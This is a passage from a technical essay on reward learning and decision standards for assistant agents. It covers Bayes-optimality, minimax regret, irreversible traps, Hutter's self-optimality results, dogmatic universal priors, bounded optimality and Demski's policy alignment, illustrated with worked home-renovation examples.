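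In a simulated grid with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues had simulated evaluators overestimate or underestimate the agent's skill. When half of the agent's moves were random, preferences from evaluators who assumed a flawless agent led to an average return of −8.45, compared with −7.36 when evaluators assumed the true noise level. But when 10% of moves were random, assuming a flawless agent led to a higher average return than the correct assumption did, 3.11 compared with 1.47.

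### Choosing when several utility functions still fit

When feedback leaves several utility functions possible, common algorithms choose one more or less arbitrarily. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the reward function that minimizes the largest possible error, with error measured according to the task at hand.

Suppose a driver who is late does 100 km/h where the limit is 50. Either he always drives that fast, or he keeps to the limit when he isn't late. An observer who picks one explanation to predict his speed on a day when he has time may be off by 50 km/h. A prediction of 75 km/h is off by at most 25, although neither explanation implies that speed. The safest reward function to use can therefore be one that the observer knows is false.

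The same reasoning applies to the owner who either wants a plain table and gives reliable feedback or wants an ornate one and gives inverted feedback. Whichever table the assistant orders, it may fall short of the best choice by 20. If it orders none, it will fall short by exactly 10. A Bayes-optimal assistant orders the table the owner more probably wants, which is better on average if its prior is right. Minimising the worst-case shortfall is one of several standards that need no prior, but it also relies on assumptions about people. Lazzati and Metelli assume that the true reward function is among those that fit the feedback, which is false if the designer has misunderstood how the feedback arises. They also note that two tasks may call for different reward functions even when the feedback is the same.

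### When more computation helps

Better planning always raises expected utility as the agent's own prior measures it. What it does to actual utility depends on how much weight the prior gives to the truth. Let that weight be $w$, let $r$ be the largest difference that the choice of policy can make under any hypothesis, and suppose approximate planning leaves the agent $\varepsilon$ short of the optimum under its prior. A short derivation bounds its shortfall against the best policy for the true hypothesis. Under the prior, that policy can beat the agent's by at most $\varepsilon$. Under the other hypotheses, which have total weight $1-w$, the agent's policy can be ahead by at most $r$. So

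$$\text{shortfall}\;\le\;\frac{(1-w)\,r+\varepsilon}{w}.$$

With $w=0.8$ and perfect planning, the agent loses at most a quarter of $r$. Each unit of planning error can add 1.25 to the loss, so more computation is worthwhile if it reduces that error. When $w$ is below one half, the bound exceeds $r$ and is uninformative, even with perfect planning.

The two-question example shows how exact planning can do harm when the assumed prior is wrong. Suppose the designer puts the probability of a reliable owner at 0.85. The optimal policy skips the test and has an expected value of 4.6. A cruder agent that always chooses the most informative question asks one of each kind and has an expected value of 4.4.

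| Agent | Owner reliable | Owner inverted | Both equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planner with prior 0.85 | 7 | −9 | −1 |
| Greedy information gain | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Under its assumed prior, the exact planner gains 0.2, but it loses 5.4 if the two types of owner are equally common. Its only available saving under that prior is to stop checking the assumption that turns out to be wrong. The cruder agent checks that assumption only by luck, because it values information for its own sake. With a different list of questions, it would have spent its effort on something irrelevant, such as the owner's taste in wine.

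A better understanding of people can do harm in the same way. The assistant that knew how a catalogue affects an owner, but still assumed that people always say what they want, showed the catalogue every time, while the assistant that didn't know about the effect showed it only by accident.

A designer with spare computing power can use it to plan further ahead or to consider more kinds of people. If an assistant's prior leaves out inverted owners, planning further ahead only makes it more efficient at getting such an owner the wrong table. If the prior gives them a probability of even 0.001, four wrong answers to free test questions are enough to reveal one. But if two hypotheses predict the same feedback in every situation, neither deeper planning nor a wider prior can distinguish them. The assistant then needs another kind of observation, or the designer has to choose an assumption about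 people.

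## Other standards than Bayes-optimality

A designer who distrusts every available prior may want to judge policies by another standard. Each standard below changes one part of the Bayes-optimal objective: the weights on the hypotheses, the time from which performance counts, the set of policies being compared, or the person whose beliefs determine the probabilities.

### Regret and the worst case

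The regret of a policy $\pi$ under hypothesis $\theta$ is what it loses compared with the best policy for that hypothesis,

$$R_\theta(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}V_\theta(\pi')-V_\theta(\pi),$$

where $V_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected utility of $\pi$ if $\theta$ is true. A *minimax-regret* policy makes the largest of these numbers as small as possible. The designer has to list the hypotheses but need not say how probable they are.

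In the two-question example, an assistant that knew the owner's taste would order the right table at once and earn 10. The table shows how far three policies fall short of 10. The figures are the same for either taste.

| Policy | Reliable owner | Inverted owner | Owner who answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order nothing and ask nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ask about the table once and order what he says | 3 | 19 | 11 |
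| Test him, then ask, and reverse his answer if he failed | 5.6 | 5.6 | 12 |

If every owner is either reliable or inverted, testing has a worst-case regret of 5.6. No policy can do better, because when all four combinations of taste and type are equally likely, the best average utility is 4.4. Every policy therefore has an average regret of at least 5.6, and its worst-case regret can't be lower than its average. A designer who wrongly put the probability of a reliable owner at 0.85 would have skipped the test, but a minimax-regret assistant tests whatever the designer believes.

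This protection lowers average utility when the designer has some knowledge of how reliable owners are. If 99% of owners are reliable, asking once yields 6.84 on average, compared with 4.4 for testing.

The standard is also very sensitive to the list of hypotheses. If the designer adds owners who answer at random, the worst regret of testing rises to 12, and the assistant's best policy by this standard is to order nothing. It then earns 0 with every owner, even if only one in a million answers at random. A Bayes-optimal assistant would hardly change its behaviour for such a rare case.

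A defender of Bayes-optimality can add that, in a finite problem, a minimax-regret policy is itself Bayes-optimal under some prior, called the *least favourable* one. If the list includes random answerers, that prior puts all its weight on them, and even a designer who would reject the prior gets its policy. This seems to me a fair criticism of long lists. But if a designer knows that owners are either reliable or inverted and has no idea how common each type is, any probability they assigned would be invented, and minimax regret is then a reasonable way to choose a policy.

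### A choice that nobody can take back

Learning theorists usually apply regret to long interactions. A set of hypotheses is *learnable* if some policy's regret per step shrinks to zero under each of them as the number of steps grows. The algorithms for repeated assistance games had a guarantee of this kind, measured against 63.2% of what the best joint policy achieves. Such a guarantee holds whichever hypothesis is true, whereas a Bayes-optimal policy need only do well on average across the hypotheses.

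Irreversible actions can make it unattainable. Suppose a builder is free only today, and the assistant must decide whether he should remove the wall between two rooms. The owner wants either one large room or two small ones, and the assistant has no way to ask him. He will live in the house for $T$ days. The right layout is worth 1 a day and the wrong one 0. If the assistant removes the wall with probability $q$, its expected regret is

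$$(1-q)\,T\ \text{ if he wants one room},\qquad q\,T\ \text{ if he wants two}.$$

At least one of these is $T/2$ or more, so no policy can bring the regret per day below one half under both hypotheses, however long the owner stays.

Now suppose the builder can come back, the owner gives his verdict after one day, and changing the layout takes five days, during which the rooms are worth 0. The assistant can pick either layout and correct it if necessary. Its regret is at most 6, or 0.006 a day over 1,000 days.

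A *trap* is a situation that an agent can't leave and where the most it can earn is much less than it could have earned outside. The set of all computable environments contains many pairs like the two owners with one wall, so no agent can learn the whole set. Proving a regret bound therefore requires a smaller set.

One way to choose a learnable set of possible worlds is to assume that a cautious starting policy rarely falls into a trap, and that its observations are enough for a bolder policy to avoid later traps. For example, an assistant might learn which walls are safe to remove by reading plans, without knocking any down. By itself this assumption excludes very little, because for any learnable set, the policy that learns it can serve as the starting policy. The assumption becomes informative only with a limit on the starting policy, such as a limit on its computing time. Also, if the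 real world contains traps that nobody can study in advance, an algorithm designed for worlds without such traps may be dangerous to run.

Whether a problem contains a trap depends on how one describes it. Suppose the owner will toss a fair coin tonight to decide which layout he wants. There is now a single hypothesis, under which every policy earns $T/2$ on average, so the assistant's regret is zero whatever it does. But an assistant that already considered the two tastes equally likely has the same choices and prospects as before. Its expected utility is $T/2$ under either description, which is an argument for judging it by expected utility. The regret bound depends on how the designer divides uncertainty between the world and the agent.

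### Doing well eventually

Early losses don't count under an asymptotic standard. Hutter calls a policy *self-optimising* if, under every hypothesis, its average reward approaches, as the horizon grows, that of an agent that knew the truth. He proves that if any policy has this property for a given set of hypotheses, the Bayes-optimal policy has it too. His proof requires a finite or countable set that contains the truth, a prior that gives every member positive probability, and bounded rewards.

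The central step is short. Suppose some policy $\tilde\pi$ has regret of at most $\Delta$ under every hypothesis. Let $\pi^*$ be the Bayes-optimal policy and $w_\theta$ the prior probability of $\theta$. Then

$$w_\theta R_\theta(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_{\theta'}w_{\theta'}R_{\theta'}(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_{\theta'}w_{\theta'}R_{\theta'}(\tilde\pi)\;\le\;\Delta,
\qquad\text{so}\qquad R_\theta(\pi^*)\le\frac{\Delta}{w_\theta}.$$

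The second inequality holds because the policy with the highest expected utility also has the lowest expected regret. In the version of the wall problem where the builder can return, $\Delta$ is 6. If the designer gave the owner's actual taste a probability of only 0.01, the bound is 600. This bound is loose, but it doesn't grow with $T$, so over 100,000 days the average loss is at most 0.006 a day.

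So a poor prior does limited damage in a learnable problem, as long as it doesn't exclude the truth. The wall problem with one visit from the builder isn't learnable, and neither is any problem with a tie, where feedback can't distinguish hypotheses that call for different actions. The proof doesn't require the agent to see its rewards, but an agent that never sees them will face such ties more often.

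Hutter's main example is the *ergodic* Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the state and some policy visits every state infinitely often. An agent with $m$ steps can act at random for roughly the first $m^{2/3}$ of them, estimate the effects of its actions, and then follow the plan that looks best. Its average shortfall per step is of order $m^{-1/3}$. With a million steps, the agent takes about 10,000 at random, and its average shortfall is 0.01 per step times a constant that depends on the problem.

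The result for future rewards fails under the usual geometric discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, about half the remaining weight always lies in the next seven steps, so the agent never has a reason to explore for long. Hutter requires the agent to look further ahead as it gets older. Giving step $k$ the weight $1/k^2$ meets this requirement, since at step 1,000 about half the remaining weight lies more than 1,000 steps away.

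### Priors that never wash out

Outside such well-behaved problems, a prior can permanently determine how an agent behaves. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for AIXI, the uncomputable agent that considers every computable environment. Its prior favours environments with short programs, and the length of a program depends on the programming language. Changing the language adds only a bounded number of errors for a system that only predicts, but they show that an agent that acts has no such guarantee.

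They take any computable policy, however bad, and construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but gives a reward of 0 for ever after the first departure. They then choose a programming language in which this environment has a very short program. They call the result a *dogmatic* prior. While the agent conforms, it sees just what it would see in a normal world, so its belief in the punishment never falls. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a small number $\varepsilon$ of the designer's choosing, the two sides of the agent's decision are

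$$P(\text{punishment})=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon},\qquad \text{value of departing}\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent is 99% sure that departing from the dogma would be punished, and it conforms as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01. Suppose its task is to predict coin-like bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and the dogma is a policy that gets every third bit right. The agent averages 1/3, while guessing at random would average 1/2. It is still Bayes-optimal under its own prior, but under another universal prior its score can be arbitrarily close to the worst possible.

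For an agent with a fixed lifetime, Leike and Hutter construct another universal prior under which every policy is optimal. The agent believes that an unknown string of random bits scrambles its actions, with all strings equally likely, so no action looks better than any other. Hutter had earlier proved that no policy beats the Bayes-optimal one under some hypothesis without doing worse under another. Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments, because for each policy some environment rewards its choices and penalizes any others.

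The one standard that survives their review is *weak asymptotic optimality*. After a history $h_k$, let $V^*(h_k)$ be the best value still available in the true environment and $V^\pi(h_k)$ the value of carrying on with $\pi$. The policy passes if, in every computable environment,

$$\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t}\big(V^*(h_k)-V^\pi(h_k)\big)\to 0.$$

AIXI fails this test, but Lattimore's agent BayesExp, which adds deliberate exploration, passes. Leike and Hutter doubt that passing is desirable, because BayesExp has to explore in ways that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. A policy can also pass by walking into a trap, because it is then compared only with the best that can still be achieved there.

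In the wall problem, the assistant can no longer improve matters once the builder has gone, so every choice passes this test, but every choice fails the test of low regret, which compares the assistant with the best policy from the start. Neither standard helps the assistant decide about the wall. A prior does, because the assistant should remove the wall if, under the prior, the owner is more likely than not to want one room.

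That is the Bayesian's best reply here, along with the point that a designer who writes a short list of hypotheses can search it for dogmas and remove them. This is much harder with a universal prior. One could require a language that translates easily to and from some reference language, but then the reference language has to be chosen, as Leike and Hutter observe, so there is still no neutral prior.

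### The best program for a given machine

All these standards ignore the time an agent spends thinking. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, object that a chess program might be certain to find the right move and still take $10^{50}$ times too long. They judge programs running on a particular machine. If $L_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, a *bounded-optimal* program is

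$$l^*\in\arg\max_{l\in L_M}\;\sum_E p(E)\,V(l,M,E),$$

where $p(E)$ is the probability of environment $E$, and $V(l,M,E)$ is the utility that results when the machine runs the program there, delays included.

This target always exists on a finite machine, because a memory of $n$ bits can hold at most $2^n$ different programs, and one of them must be best. For eight megabytes, or about 67 million bits, that limit has some 20 million digits.

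We can apply an example from Russell and Subramanian, which has three decision procedures, to an assistant buying in a sale. The sale is equally likely to end at any moment in the next ten seconds. When it ends, the assistant sends the order recommended by the best procedure it has finished, or earns 0 if it has finished none. Procedure A takes 2 seconds and gives an order worth 0.2 on average. B takes 5 seconds and gives one worth 0.5, and C takes 7 seconds and gives one worth 0.7. B finishes in time with probability one half, so running B alone is worth 0.25 on average.

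| Program | Value on this machine | Value on a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| A, then B | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| A, then C | 0.21 | 0.455 |

The assistant should run B on the slower machine, either alone or after A, and C on the faster one. If it knew when the sale would end, it should run the best single procedure that finishes in time.

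Finding the best program is easy in this family. At least one optimal program runs its procedures in increasing order of quality. When the deadline is uniformly distributed over an interval, an algorithm by Russell and Subramanian finds such a program in about $n^3$ steps for $n$ procedures. They simulated a mail-sorting machine that could choose among 40 neural networks of different speeds. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network.

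But these algorithms assume that the procedures and their qualities are already known, and finding good procedures can be as hard as any problem in the earlier section on hardness. For example, a machine might have to satisfy as many clauses as possible over $n$ variables, with room for only $n$ bits and a few instructions for reading them out. Its best program stores an optimal setting of the variables. Finding that program means solving an NP-hard problem, so in general finding a bounded-optimal program is no easier than finding a Bayes-optimal policy.

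But the designer can do this search in advance, and the finished program may be short and fast. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be difficult to achieve over larger sets of programs. They suggest a looser standard, under which a program is good enough if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine. For unknown deadlines, they build a program that runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on, one after another. On a machine four times as fast, it does at least as well as the best program for the original machine.

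Bounded optimality maximises the same expected utility as Bayes-optimality, but over fewer policies. A Bayesian has little to object to in this standard, because it still uses the prior $p(E)$, but it also inherits any error in that prior.

### Using the person's beliefs as well

So far the agent has applied its own probabilities to the owner's utility function. In the forum post *Policy Alignment*, Demski argues that it should use the owner's probabilities too. Write $U$ for the owner's utility function, $P_R$ for the agent's probabilities, $P_H$ for the owner's, and $e$ for the agent's information. An agent that learns values maximises the first of these quantities, and a *policy-aligned* agent tries to maximise the second:

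$$\mathbb{E}_{P_R}[\,U\mid a,e\,],\qquad \mathbb{E}_{P_H}[\,U\mid \text{the agent does } a \text{ whenever it has information } e\,].$$

Part of the motivation is that choices reveal probability and utility only in combination, a result that Demski traces to Jeffrey and Bolker. Suppose an owner acts as if flooding would cost him 10 on average. He may think a flood has probability 0.01 and would cost him 1,000, or probability 0.1 and would cost him 100. (His bets on floods would not show which if money might also be worth more to him after a flood.) An assistant that itself gives a flood probability 0.1 would expect a loss of 100 in the first case and 10 in the second. A flood barrier for 50 is worth buying only in the first case, but the assistant can't determine from the owner's choices which case holds, even if he is perfectly rational. A policy-aligned assistant needs only the product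 of the owner's probability and cost, 10, and does not buy the barrier.

A value learner and a policy-aligned agent can act differently when they disagree with the owner about facts and there is no time to resolve the disagreement. Suppose removing a wall is worth 10 if the wall carries no weight and −50 if it does. The assistant is 95% sure that removal is safe, so by its own beliefs the expected value of removal is 7. The owner thinks the odds are even and distrusts the assistant's judgement of walls, so by his beliefs the expected value is −20. The value learner removes the wall, and the policy-aligned agent leaves it alone. Leaving it alone gives up an average gain of 7 if the assistant's probabilities are accurate, and avoids an average loss of 20 if the owner's are.

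The owner's view of the assistant matters because he is judging a policy. If he believed the assistant was right 99% of the time when it called a wall safe, he would expect removing such walls to be worth 9.4 on average, and the policy-aligned assistant would remove this one.

Demski uses the same reasoning to answer a commenter who imagined an assistant that knows the winning lottery numbers but can't explain how. The commenter said the assistant should surely buy the ticket, even if its owner would rather it didn't. Demski replied that the assistant will buy the ticket if the owner considers it well calibrated about lotteries, and that otherwise the owner has no reason to want it to.

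The same commenter asked how such an agent could do better than a person, when the usual explanation would be that it has better probabilities. Demski answered that it can search through more plans, and can use any algorithm whose probabilities the owner trusts more than his own. The commenter pointed out that if the agent instead wins approval by explaining its plans, it is serving beliefs that it can manipulate. Others objected that a policy is an even cruder target than a set of values, and so easier to satisfy in unintended ways. Some also said they wanted a helper precisely for results they couldn't foresee.

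Wei Dai, who suggested the name "policy alignment", thought the answer depends on what probabilities are. If they describe something objective, such as how real each possible world is, a more intelligent agent should work them out itself. If they express how much a person cares about each possible world, the agent should learn them from that person. Demski supports the proposal only to the extent that he accepts *updateless* decision theory, in which an agent judges its policies by the probabilities it started with, and he does not wholly accept that theory. One commenter would build an agent that uses its own beliefs but asks for clarification when its choice differs too much from what the owner would approve. In the wall example, that works only if the builder can wait for an answer.

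A policy-aligned agent also needs a prior, which must cover the owner's beliefs as well as his utility function and feedback. Demski acknowledges that people's beliefs are probably incoherent, so the agent has to decide which of them to take seriously. As with the refused flu vaccine, the designer must still make an assumption about how much the owner's refusal to remove a wall reflects his tastes and how much it reflects his beliefs.
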